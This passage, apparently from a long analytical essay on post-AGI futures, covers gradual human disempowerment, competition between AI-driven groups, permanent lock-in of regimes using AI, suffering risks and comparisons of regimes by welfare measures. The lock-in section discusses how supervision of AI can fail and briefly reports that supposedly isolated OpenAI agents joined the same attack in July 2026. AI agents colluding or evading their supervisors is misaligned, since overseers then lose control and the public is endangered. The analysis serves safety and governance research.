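| 100 | 71% | 53% |
| 500 | 99% | 53% |

Competition takes very little from people if a good life needs only a fixed amount of food, space, company and medicine, and the population stays the same. But if the population grows with wealth, or if people want their welfare spending to rise with their income, a group that spends on welfare ends up with almost nothing compared with groups that don't.

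The slower-growing group could still be very rich in absolute terms. At 9 percent a year, it would have about 5,500 times its original resources after a century. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, doubts that such abundance would last. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #4*, he calls post-scarcity "a nonsense term" because whoever grows fastest soon uses up any abundance. Land and energy are limited, so neither group in the example could grow at these rates for 500 years. Once they had to compete for the same sunlight, a group with 1 percent of the wealth could keep its share only if the other respected its property.

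### When institutions no longer need people

Duvenaud also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the best-known account of how people could lose influence without a sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But the systems also depend on human work and thought, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence does more to keep them serving people. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

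In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and household spending accounts for about 70 percent. Firms provide what people want largely because people earn wages and spend them. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. If AI can do almost all mental work better than people, workers may have no other jobs to move to. Firms that kept people in charge of decisions would lose business to firms that didn't. Rising wages wouldn't be a reliable sign that workers were safe, since in a model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

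States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Many governments built schools and extended rights because they wanted productive workers and willing troops. States that live on oil money depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might be similar. Automated police and soldiers would make coups easier and leave such a state with little reason to fear a revolt.

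Culture has had a similar safeguard. Harmful ideologies have often spread, but those that ruined their believers usually disappeared with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology alive without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example in "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in 2023. News stories and users' posts about Sydney became part of later models' training data, and even other companies' models readily imitated it. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

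Governments could address the economic problem by taxing AI and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on their work. The payments would last only as long as the government wanted to make them, and companies would be using their growing wealth to influence the government. Asking the state to protect people from harmful AI culture would similarly give it power over what they read and say.

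Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but have little say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food and energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. Ownership might not protect people's influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which started from a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs in the Industrial Revolution. Many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations, however, so they are an example of relative disempowerment only.

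The researchers suggest measuring how much of the economy AI controls, taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and giving people AI delegates to represent them. They consider limits on AI mostly a stopgap, because countries that adopt them may fall behind countries that don't. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent disempowerment.

### Would people let it happen?

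The story seems to require people to do little about their own decline. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one include only feedback that makes things worse. People form movements, go on strike and vote for parties that promise to reverse a trend. They also act on what they expect, as when customers who believe their bank will fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Jedlička thinks the expectation of superintelligence could produce a "social singularity", a sudden break in how society works, before the technology arrives.

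The objection is a strong criticism of forecasts that extend a smooth trend. The calls in 2026 to pace AI development were a reaction to what people expected AI to become, and they may change its course. But Kulveit and colleagues partly answer the objection, because they expect people's power to resist to decline too. A general strike would be devastating while workers produce most of a country's output, but it would do little damage if they produced 1 percent. Resistance is therefore much more likely to succeed early, when the harm is still hard to see. Jedlička's account isn't especially comforting, because the conflicts that interrupt a gradual decline could be violent.

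International competition may also limit what voters can achieve. The political scientist Morgan MacInnes and colleagues argue that when states compete, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". They say citizens gained rights partly because states with educated, loyal populations won wars, and that new technology could make harsher states stronger.

MacInnes presented this work at the July 2025 workshop, and Liam Patell of the Centre for the Governance of AI replied directly. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Patell used a model from evolutionary game theory to argue that competing states can settle into an arrangement that preserves their citizens' welfare under certain conditions, such as when there are only two states. The United States and China might meet that condition, as long as no third power becomes strong enough to compete with them.

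### Growing first, or holding on to territory

A group that cares about welfare could postpone spending on it. In the growth example, the group would match its rival's growth of 10 percent a year and spend on good lives once the competition was over. This works only if the competition ends and the group can tell when it has. If the group started spending while its rival was still growing, its share would fall from 50 to 29 percent over the next century, just as if it had spent from the start. As with a long reflection, people who died during the wait would not benefit. The group would also have to keep its values while it waited, and after 300 years of sacrificing leisure to growth, its members might no longer want leisure.

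Secure borders are a more promising answer, because a rival's faster growth is harmless if the rival can't take what others have. If borders became secure after 100 years in the growth example, the slower group would keep its 29 percent permanently. Borders in space may be naturally secure, because an attacker would have to send enormous resources across such great distances, while whoever arrived first could defend a star system with a small part of what it contained.

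Nobody knows whether defence would take so few resources. The most efficient structures for collecting a star's energy might be easy targets, and physics might allow someone to destroy a region that they couldn't conquer. A large advantage for defenders would also make arriving first more important, and Assadi expects that race to favour whoever most wants to copy themselves. Borders wouldn't stop competition inside a territory, so each group would still need rules for its own members.

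### Keeping values fixed

Human values change from one generation to the next, partly because people die and can't read their children's minds. AI systems might be able to design successors with exactly the same goals. Competition would then have no new values to select from, and if every group also copied the best strategy, each would keep its share. The future would depend on the values that people or AI systems had when this became possible, so it would go well only if those values were good.

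The argument assumes that checking a successor's goals takes almost no time. Suppose designing a new generation of AI takes nine months and checking its goals takes another three. In nine years, a careful group produces nine generations, while a reckless group that skips the checks produces twelve. If each generation is twice as capable as the last, the reckless group's AI is then eight times as capable as the careful group's. But its goals may be quite different from the ones the group started with, so the values that prevail may be ones nobody chose.

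Competition puts pressure on every group to check its successors less carefully. The pressure has limits, since a group whose successors keep turning on it won't stay strong for long. An agreement among all the groups to make the same checks would remove the advantage of skipping them, but each group would need a way to verify that the others were complying.

### Whether competition rewards kindness

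Competition might also protect much of what people value, because cooperation is often a good way to win. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, discussed this at a second workshop in San Diego in December 2025. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, he contrasts "AI monotheism", in which one system improves itself until it far surpasses all others, with "AI polytheism", in which many systems compete, and asks how human values could survive under polytheism. One reason for hope is that many other animals care for their young and form friendships, which suggests that these habits are useful enough to evolve repeatedly.

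Andrew Critch takes a related approach in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*. The name refers to Thomas Schelling, who studied how people can coordinate without talking to each other. Critch imagines a very diverse population of intelligent beings who try to give the same answer to a moral question. They know only the question and the pressures of survival and growth that shape successful civilisations. They might well agree, for example, that it is wrong to rob a trading partner.

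A commenter in *when does competition lead to recognisable values*, a LessWrong discussion of Millidge's talk, accepts that evolution and game theory explain many human drives, but worries that calling the drives competition favours "human values" is a sleight of hand. An AI might cooperate reliably with its partners and still have no interest in music or in anybody's happiness.

Cooperation also brings an advantage only when the other party has something to offer. Farmers fed and sheltered their working horses, but got rid of most of them once they had tractors. Markets have the same limit, because they serve people's wishes in proportion to how much money they have. Competition between AI systems might therefore lead the strong to treat each other well while doing little for people, animals or digital minds with no bargaining power.

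### What the workshops concluded

After the July 2025 workshop, Duvenaud, who helped to organise it, said that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible way for human interests to be respected after AGI. The best plan he knew of was to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights held. He worried that the event might make it look as though experts were calmly dealing with the problem, and he wished the organisers had pressed the speakers for more precise predictions.

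Some participants in San Diego thought alignment would be fairly easy and wanted to solve the remaining problems, while others thought it was hard and hoped those problems would persuade people to stop building AGI. One practical conclusion was that a basic income for the whole world would be enormously expensive. Paying $10 a day to each of about 8 billion people would cost roughly a quarter of what the world now produces. If AI made the world economy a hundred times larger, the same payments would take about a quarter of 1 percent of output, so the difficult period would be before that growth arrived, when many people might already have lost their jobs.

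A third workshop took place in Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026. Its announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, lists talks on subjects ranging from "A typical, reasonably-good future" to "The Mechanics of Pausing AGI". One question for discussion was whether any stable arrangement would preserve human values that don't help anyone compete.

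## Could a bad regime last, and which would bring the most suffering?

Competition could lead to a future shaped by values that nobody chose. A power strong enough to end competition could instead impose its own values, good or terrible, for as long as it survived. Regimes that planned to last forever have so far failed, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted only 12 years. But *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that with AGI an institution could pursue almost any set of goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

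Past regimes ended because foreigners invaded, rulers died, new technology favoured different values, or soldiers and officials changed sides. A world government would face no foreign invaders, and AI soldiers and officials would not age, nor would they rebel if they shared the regime's goals. Loyal staff would probably do more than an immortal ruler to keep a regime in power. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged.

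### How an institution could keep its goals

The argument has four steps: the institution stores its values without loss, builds AI systems that carry them out, stops those systems from drifting, and defends itself against everyone else.

Written rules preserve values poorly. The Bible's writers, for example, didn't record enough of their views for anyone now to work out what they would have thought of gene editing. An AI system could spend years discussing difficult cases with an institution's founders, and engineers could then save an exact copy of it to answer questions later. Computers occasionally corrupt data, but the institution could keep several copies and go by the majority. If each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of getting a particular bit wrong between checks, the majority of three copies is wrong about three times in a million, and the majority of seven about 35 times in a trillion.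 With copies all over the world, only a global disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy the record.

Making AI systems carry out the stored values requires alignment, which nobody has solved. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in needs only an easier version of it. Human-level AI would be enough, so nobody would have to align a superintelligence. A dominant institution could ban competing systems, so it could use slow and expensive ways of checking its own. And its AI wouldn't need exactly the right goals. A system that enforces a ban on certain weapons could misjudge some borderline cases and still stop every serious violation.

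Even a well-aligned AI has to keep learning about the world, and learning might change what it wants, as it often does in people. To guard against this, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI for each hard question, explain the situation and ask for a ruling. It could brief several copies in different ways and compare their answers. It could also reset the AI systems that do routine work and have them supervised by copies that have been exposed to less new information.

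Majority votes work well against random drift. If each of 11 copies has an independent 10 percent chance of having drifted, the chance that most of them have is about one in 3,400. But voting does not help if an argument persuades every copy. To guard against this, the institution could keep its AI systems from hearing the argument, forbid philosophy altogether or, at the extreme, halt all technical progress so that no new questions arise.

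The argument that the institution could defend itself against outsiders assumes it already has no serious military or economic rival. Natural disasters would be a small threat. Toby Ord estimates a one in 10,000 chance per century that one causes human extinction or a collapse without recovery. At that rate, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years. Machines would have a better chance, since they don't need crops and could run on nuclear power if dust blocked the sun.

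To stop human opponents, the institution would have to prevent them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or leaving to settle space beyond its reach. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain. At that price, having an AI watch each of 8 billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times the world's annual output. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the cost would fall to $7 trillion a year. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

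### How well the steps hold up

Finnveden and colleagues consider the steps in their argument about storage and defence solid, but are less certain about those on alignment and drift. They are most confident that a regime could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could give up growth and new ideas to avoid change. To last for trillions of years, a regime would have to leave Earth before the sun destroyed it, and might meet a stronger alien civilisation. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a regime could last that long.

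They are confident about defence only for an institution that already dominates the world. It is much less certain that anyone could reach that position, as the disputes about leads between AI projects suggest. They also worry that a cyberattack could do more damage in a centralised world than in a decentralised one.

The remedies for drift can also fail. Resetting an AI to its original state brings back any flaw its makers missed. Supervision depends on the supervisor not siding with the system it supervises, yet in July 2026 hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents joined the same attack. A dominant institution would have far more time than today's companies to look for such flaws, but it would have to find all the important ones.

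Another objection is that careful moral thought might lead every society to much the same conclusions. If it did, as Finnveden and colleagues concede, only institutions that refused to think about some questions could keep very different values, but a dictator would have an obvious reason to refuse.

They claim that lock-in is possible but don't estimate how likely it is. Perhaps hardly anyone would build a regime they couldn't later change. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, doesn't dismiss the possibility of permanent totalitarian rule but judges it unlikely, because a regime would have to overcome serious technical problems and resistance from its own citizens and the rest of the world.

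That reassurance weakens over long periods because small yearly risks add up. If there were a 0.1 percent chance each year of entering a state nobody could leave, the chance of having entered it would be 63 percent after 1,000 years and over 99 percent after 5,000. A society could avoid this only by pushing the yearly chance towards zero and keeping it there, which would itself take a very stable arrangement. A regime also needn't be permanent from the start. Forethought describes a dictator who holds power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and gets AGI before the twenty years end.

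Lock-in isn't always bad. The same methods could protect elections or basic rights while leaving everything else open to change by vote. Lock-in also doesn't require a single ruler. Rival states could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise that none of them could later break. This would help because a rising power can't otherwise credibly promise to keep an old bargain.

### Futures between extinction and the best

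Whether a mediocre permanent regime is a serious problem depends on how much the futures in which humanity survives can differ in value. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, Maxipok, that people who want to do the most good for everyone should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome". An OK outcome is one without an existential catastrophe, which is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In Forethought's bioweapons example, Maxipok therefore favours the world government, however much value the future loses under it.

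Maxipok would be a good rule if nearly all futures were either almost worthless or close to the best possible. Forethought considers three reasons to believe this and finds them all inadequate.

An immortal dictator might not care what is good, or might avoid learning it. Even people who had everything they wanted for themselves might spend the rest of their wealth on building endless temples. These are reasons to doubt the view that any reasonably good society will keep improving until it is close to the best.

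Another argument is that value has an upper limit, which most surviving civilisations would approach. Forethought replies that misery seems to have no comparable limit. A world with ten times as many beings in agony seems about ten times as bad, so bad futures could still differ enormously in how bad they are.

The last is that the best use of resources may be so much better than any other that the rest count for almost nothing. Forethought has no firm view on this, but points out that different groups could divide the resources. If one group put 30 percent of them to the best use, and everyone else's use were worth a thousandth as much per unit, the future would have about 30 percent of the highest possible value. Raising that group's share to 31 percent would improve the future without preventing any catastrophe.

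Forethought thinks lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. It therefore recommends delaying irreversible decisions, for example by making laws on digital minds expire unless legislators renew them, and improving the decisions that can't wait.

A commenter on the EA Forum essay *Against Maxipok* argued that most lock-ins with predictable effects would leave the world with less than a tenth of the value it could have had. They would then be existential catastrophes, which Maxipok already covers. If so, supporters and critics of Maxipok would both try to prevent a permanent dictatorship, but they might disagree about a world government that was safe, slightly oppressive and impossible to remove.

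### Kinds of suffering risk

Some lasting regimes could contain far more suffering than the world does now. A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann 2018) sets the threshold at several orders of magnitude above today's total. Factory farming falls short of that scale, although people kill about 70 billion land animals a year for meat. Most s-risk scenarios therefore involve settling space or running vast numbers of digital minds.

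Suffering can be a by-product of other things that people or AI systems want. Farms keep animals in miserable conditions because this is the cheapest way to produce meat, and owners of digital minds might also treat them badly to save money. Scientists might simulate the evolution of life in enough detail that the simulated animals could suffer. Game designers might put characters who have feelings in violent games. Settlers might spread wildlife to other planets, where the animals would face hunger, disease and predators.

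Other suffering is deliberate. Its causes include sadism, hatred of another group, a desire for revenge, and threats meant to make an opponent give in.

Natural suffering happens without anyone causing it, as when wild animals starve. Baumann worries least about this kind, because there is no sign of life elsewhere in the universe. If such life exists, people might leave it to suffer because they were indifferent, had other priorities, or feared making matters worse.

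All these scenarios are speculative. Baumann calls his examples informed guesses and warns that a vivid scenario can seem more likely than it is. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, considers the worst outcomes much less likely than human extinction. Few people or AI systems would want suffering for its own sake, and concern for other beings has widened over time. It might also be easy to design digital minds that work well without suffering.

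### Under one ruler

A cruel ruler is the simplest route to deliberately inflicted suffering. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, observe that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. DiGiovanni adds that these traits tend to occur together and with a talent for manipulation, so people who enjoy hurting others may be unusually good at gaining power.

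A ruler need not be sadistic to cause lasting suffering. Many people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence requires, and a permanent ruler could act on that belief indefinitely. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that fanatics might still endorse their values after ideal reflection. An AI that did what a fanatic would want after such reflection would then be no better than one that simply obeyed. On this view, the worst futures may come from AI that faithfully serves fanatics rather than from misaligned AI.

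A ruler could also cause enormous suffering through indifference. Slaveholders mostly wanted cheap labour, and slavery persisted because they gave little moral weight to the people who did the work. If a ruler ran ten trillion digital workers and 1 percent of them suffered, 100 billion minds would be suffering, about 12 times the number of people alive now. Whether the ruler fixed this might depend on the cost.

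The methods that make a regime permanent could also make its moral mistakes permanent. A government that bans new moral ideas to keep its values from changing may never learn that its workers suffer. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that constantly resetting and testing AI systems would raise severe ethical problems if those systems have interests of their own, though some designs might make this harmless.

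However, a single ruler who cared about suffering could do a great deal of good. They could protect every digital mind with one law and wouldn't have to weaken it to keep up with a rival.

### Under rival powers

Rival powers can threaten one another, and a power that cares about suffering is open to threats that an indifferent one would ignore. Suppose one power threatens to create suffering that another values at −100 unless it receives resources worth 20. The target does better to hand over the resources if it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that the threat is real. The threatener therefore gains by visibly committing itself, for instance by building AI systems that will carry out the threat whatever happens. The target can make the threat pointless by visibly committing itself never to give in.

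Both sides may commit before either knows what the other has done. If each independently has a 10 percent chance of doing this in any dispute, both will do it in about 1 percent of disputes. Over 100 disputes, there is a 63 percent chance that someone carries out at least one threat, even though both sides would have preferred a deal. *CLR's work on multi-agent systems*, an overview of research at the Center on Long-Term Risk, ranks several kinds of deliberately caused suffering among the largest s-risks in expectation and lists designing more cooperative AI among the most promising remedies.

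War adds to the danger because it encourages hatred and the desire for revenge. Rivalry could also increase suffering as a by-product. Each power might run large numbers of simulated minds to predict what its opponents will do. Competition also puts pressure on values more widely, so each power might treat its digital workers badly to save money. A treaty to protect digital minds would be hard to enforce, because inspectors would need to see what runs on a rival's most secret computers.

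But rivals can also correct one another. Caplan argues that Soviet Communist Party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Such comparisons would help digital workers only if somebody with power cared about those workers.

### Under an AI whose goals are almost right

Most goals an AI might acquire by accident have nothing to do with suffering. An AI that wanted only to make paper clips would cause suffering as a by-product, if at all. An AI trained to care about minds would treat suffering as important, so a small mistake could make it pursue the wrong thing very effectively. For example, it might create as many "happy" minds as possible using a mistaken idea of happiness. DiGiovanni calls such cases near misses, and cites a minor one at OpenAI, where researchers were training a language model to avoid text that people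 rated badly and a bug made it produce as much of that text as it could.

Alignment research might therefore do harm as well as good. Suppose it raises the chance of full success from 30 to 50 percent and the chance of a near miss from 2 to 4 percent, while the chance of an indifferent AI falls from 68 to 46 percent. If suffering is 1 under an indifferent AI, 0.1 under full success and X under a near miss, expected suffering changes from 0.71 + 0.02X to 0.51 + 0.04X. The research then reduces expected suffering if a near miss is less than ten times as bad as an indifferent AI, and increases it if a near miss is more than ten times as bad.

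DiGiovanni doubts that alignment work reliably reduces s-risks, partly for this reason and partly because such work would also help cruel people control AI. He sees a stronger case for research on preventing destructive conflict between AI systems. Other writers who put suffering first think alignment work probably helps, since an AI that cared about suffering would give up some efficiency to avoid it.

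### Whether one power or many is worse

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk have taken different positions on this, depending on the kind of suffering they had in mind. Those who study conflict start by presuming that one dominant power would be better, because it would have nobody left to fight. But they doubt it is that simple, since scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether a world with one, two or many great powers is safest. Althaus and Baumann worry more about who gains power, which makes a single ruler look more dangerous. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues for moving away from a single power, but concedes that many actors might then be able to launch attacks that threaten civilisation.

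Suppose each ruler has a 3 percent chance of being cruel, and a cruel ruler would use all their resources to cause suffering. Under one ruler, there is a 3 percent chance that all resources are used this way. With five rulers who have equal resources and independent chances of being cruel, there is a 14 percent chance that at least one is cruel, but each controls only a fifth of the resources. The expected share of resources used to cause suffering is 3 percent in both cases, so an argument that either arrangement is worse needs further assumptions.

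| Assumption | One ruler | Five powers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else differs | 3% | 3% |
| The fight for sole power doubles the chance of a cruel winner | 6% | 3% |
| The other powers stop a cruel one half the time | 3% | 1.5% |
| They stop it half the time, but conflict uses another 2% of resources to cause suffering | 3% | 3.5% |

People who fear a single ruler more than several rival powers have to assume that cruel people are especially likely to win sole power, or that rivals would restrain a cruel ruler. The second is questionable, because governments have often tolerated atrocities in other countries when intervening was dangerous. People who fear several powers more have to assume that very capable AI systems would still sometimes fail to reach a deal. Nobody has good estimates of how likely any of these assumptions are to be true.

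While the halt lasted, a world that stopped short of superintelligence would probably lack the means to create suffering on an astronomical scale, though the surveillance needed to enforce the halt could help a cruel government. Communities under shared rules would be safer than rival powers only if whoever enforced the rules could stop threats and protect beings who can't leave.

How decisions are made may matter more than how many powers there are. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks* suggests that even slight concern for suffering could do much to reduce it if politics produced a fair compromise between different values. A minority that cared strongly about digital workers could then often get its way, as Arbital expects a minority that cares about animals to do. A single world authority under joint control could allow such bargains without the danger of war, but a minority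 with no share of control would have nothing to bargain with.

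## The regimes compared by different measures of welfare

Suffering is only part of welfare. A regime with a higher risk of a terrible outcome may also have a better chance of an excellent one, and whether the risk is worth taking depends on how one measures welfare.

### An invented example

Suppose the future can end in four ways, and compare a single world authority with several rival powers. All the numbers are invented.

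| Outcome | Value | One authority | Several powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-best | 100 | 30% | 5% |
| Middling | 40 | 40% | 75% |
| Empty | 0 | 20% | 15% |
| Terrible | −100 | 10% | 5% |

One authority has the higher expected total welfare, at 30 + 16 − 10 = 36, against 5 + 30 − 5 = 30 for several powers. But several powers have an 80 percent chance of an outcome that is at least middling, against 70 percent for one authority, and half the chance of a terrible one. Someone who mainly wants a decent future, or to avoid a terrible one, should prefer several powers.

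The totals also depend on the value assigned to a terrible outcome. The ranking of the two regimes reverses at −220. At −300, the totals are 16 for one authority and 20 for several powers. Below −700, both totals are negative, so an empty world would be better than either regime.

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) uses gambles to define values like these. Valuing a middling future at 40 means judging it exactly as good as a gamble with a 40 percent chance of the best future and a 60 percent chance of extinction. A terrible future is worth −100 if an even gamble between it and a near-best future is exactly as good as extinction. It is worth −300 if the near-best future must have a 75 percent chance for the gamble to be as good as extinction. Few people have firm opinions about such gambles.

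### What evidence could settle the numbers

The chances in the example are claims about the world, so evidence could in principle correct them, but it would have to be very precise. The two totals would be equal if one authority had a 27 percent chance of a near-best outcome and a 13 percent chance of a terrible one, a change of three points in each.

There has never been a world government, so the closest comparison is with national ones. In *Shrinking dictators*, Easterly and Pennings tried to estimate how much each national leader contributed to economic growth. They found that average growth during a leader's time in office is a poor guide to the leader's own contribution, especially in autocracies, where growth is more erratic. We can therefore learn little from national growth records about whether a world ruler would be good for welfare.

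Tests of particular safeguards would be more useful. Engineers could try to defeat the shared kill switches that joint control depends on. Researchers could let AI agents bargain over thousands of simulated disputes and count how often one carries out a threat. These tests might show that an estimated 10 percent chance of a terrible outcome is far too high or too low, but they probably couldn't settle a difference of three percentage points. No experiment can show whether a terrible future is worth −100 or −300, because that is a moral judgement.

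### Whether value keeps rising with resources

The value of the middling outcome matters just as much, because several powers lead to it three times out of four.

| Value of a middling outcome | One authority | Several powers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 | 0 |
| 40 | 36 | 30 |
| 57 | 43 | 43 |
| 80 | 52 | 60 |

The lowest and highest values in the table come from an illustration by Moorhouse and MacAskill. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with little suffering among animals or digital minds. They put this world at a ten-thousandth of the value of the best feasible future if value keeps rising in proportion to resources, and at 80 percent if value levels off. A measure that counts only people now alive should also be near the bottom of the table, since settling distant galaxies would do little for them.

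The fraction is so small on the first view because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Even an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way and went no further would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. Most resources would also have to go to the best use, which could be far better than the alternatives. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The question is undecided, because there is also some evidence the other way. Forethought notes that perceived brightness and loudness rise much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and that most people in its straw polls would refuse a gamble with even odds of death or an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences.

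A limit on value doesn't always make a good future easy to reach. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, value rises almost in proportion to resources, as it would without a limit. A happy solar system can come close to the limit only if the limit applies to humanity's own contribution.

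If value has upper and lower limits, it also matters how good and bad things combine. One method applies separate limits to the good and the bad and then adds the results. Suppose a solar system of happy people gets more than halfway to the upper limit, and a solar system of misery gets equally far towards the lower one. A civilisation spread over 10²² star systems would then lose more than half of the possible value if just one of them were miserable. Another method subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limits, which makes the result much less sensitive to small amounts of misery. But a million galaxies of bliss and a million of misery would then cancel out, and adding one happy solar system would raise the future's value from zero to more than half of the maximum.

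Moorhouse and MacAskill find this last result so strange that they consider the forgiving view unlikely, and conclude that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. They admit that their own conclusion is also counterintuitive, because it implies that a 60 percent chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful.

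People who are unsure which view of value is right can't simply average the views. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safe option, with a 90 percent chance of the common-sense utopia, and a bold one, with a 70 percent chance of the best future and a 10 percent chance of the worst. They consider three views, on which value has no limits, has limits in both directions, or has a limit only on how good things can get. If the best future is fixed at 1 and extinction at 0, averaging the views makes the bold option far worse than extinction, because the worst future is worth −10,000 on the third view. Another method, based on what each pair of views agrees on, strongly favours the bold option. The choice between one authority and several powers has a similar structure.

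### A narrow target, and trade between values

A single flaw can also make a future fall far short. Moorhouse and MacAskill list flaws such as the wrong idea of happiness, a ban on the most valuable activities, or vast numbers of identical lives if variety matters. They model the value of a future as the product of several factors, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03. Three quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034, and only one in a thousand is worth more than 0.48.

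*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls this model a major mistake because people could easily create futures of negative value. If one of the model's five factors could instead fall anywhere between −1 and 1, the average value of the future would be zero.

People might still reach a narrow target if some of them aim at it and can trade with the rest. MacAskill once thought that if humanity survived, the future would on average have less than 1 percent of its possible value. According to Forethought, the arguments about trade raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 percent. The averages in the invented example are much higher, at 45 for non-empty futures under one authority and 35 for those under several powers.

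Trade works best between people who want different things or who can satisfy their wishes with the same resources. People who value only bliss and people who value only wisdom could agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. Two groups who want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have much less to offer each other, although their values look more alike. Trade helps least where value rises in proportion to resources and each side has its own ideal use for them, which is also where the target for a good future is narrowest.

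Concentrated power is another obstacle, because there may be nobody in power to bargain for the right values. If one person in a thousand holds those values, a group of ten rulers chosen at random has about a 1 percent chance of including such a person, while a randomly chosen assembly of 10,000 almost certainly includes one. Majority rule can also fail if the majority bans what a minority values most.

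In the worked example, suppose trade raised the several powers' chance of a near-best outcome from 5 to 15 percent and lowered their chance of a middling one by the same 10 percentage points. Their total would rise from 30 to 36, the same as under one authority. But if bargaining also led to threats that shifted a little over four percentage points of probability from middling outcomes to terrible ones, the gain would disappear.

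### Counting animals and digital minds

All the values so far assume a decision about whose lives count. Suppose the middling outcome is worth 40 to people, but counting farm animals and overworked digital minds lowers it to −10. One authority then scores 16 and several powers score −7.5. If the digital minds instead enjoy their lives and raise the middling outcome to 70, several powers score 52.5 and one authority scores 48. So the ranking can depend on the lives of beings that neither regime's constitution mentions.

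The evidence for consciousness is stronger in animals than in AI systems. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which combines experts' judgements about rival theories of consciousness, finds strong support for consciousness in chickens but not in today's AI systems. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering from animal farming may already outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries.

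Digital minds could matter more because of their numbers. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026) projects that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with a range covering several orders of magnitude. Shiller counts systems with visible traits such as stable goals and a consistent personality, whether or not they feel anything. In a typical projection, most are companions and assistants, whose number depends on how many people want one. The average projection depends more on unlikely scenarios with huge numbers of simulated people or automated office workers.

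In the ForeCast podcast interview *Consciousness and Competition*, Joe Carlsmith roughly estimates that one advanced AI chip does about as much computation as a human brain. About four million such chips were already installed. He expects biological brains eventually to do a tiny share of all computation. If welfare scales with computation, which is a large assumption, nearly all welfare would then be digital.

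Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts using a stricter definition of digital minds that requires subjective experience. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that such minds would exist by 2050, and expected their combined capacity for welfare to match that of a billion people within five years of the first one. Respondents leaned slightly towards expecting the lives of digital minds to be good overall, but 20 percent expected them to be bad. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already took the subject seriously.

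The median forecasts also put 40 percent of production in the United States and 30 percent in China. An agreement between the two governments might therefore protect most digital minds, at least at first, so a regime of rival powers looks somewhat better than it would if production were spread over fifty countries.

No regime in this comparison gives animals or digital minds much say. States vote in a world authority, and investors vote in a company. Rival powers answer to their own citizens at best. Communities under shared rules protect members who can leave, and an AI that follows humanity's extrapolated wishes consults only living humans. A halt would keep many digital minds from existing but would not change conditions for farm animals. The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey leaned slightly towards thinking that a ban on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good. The total view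 would count any good lives prevented by such a ban as a loss.

People have often extended rights because those who lacked them protested, went on strike and built movements. Forethought points out that chickens can't do this, and that developers could design digital minds that never complain. But if digital minds could vote, whoever could copy them fastest would soon control the electorate. Forethought proposes giving each country a fixed share of votes in a world authority, which would keep one country from outvoting the others by copying digital minds, but digital citizens could still become the majority inside a country.

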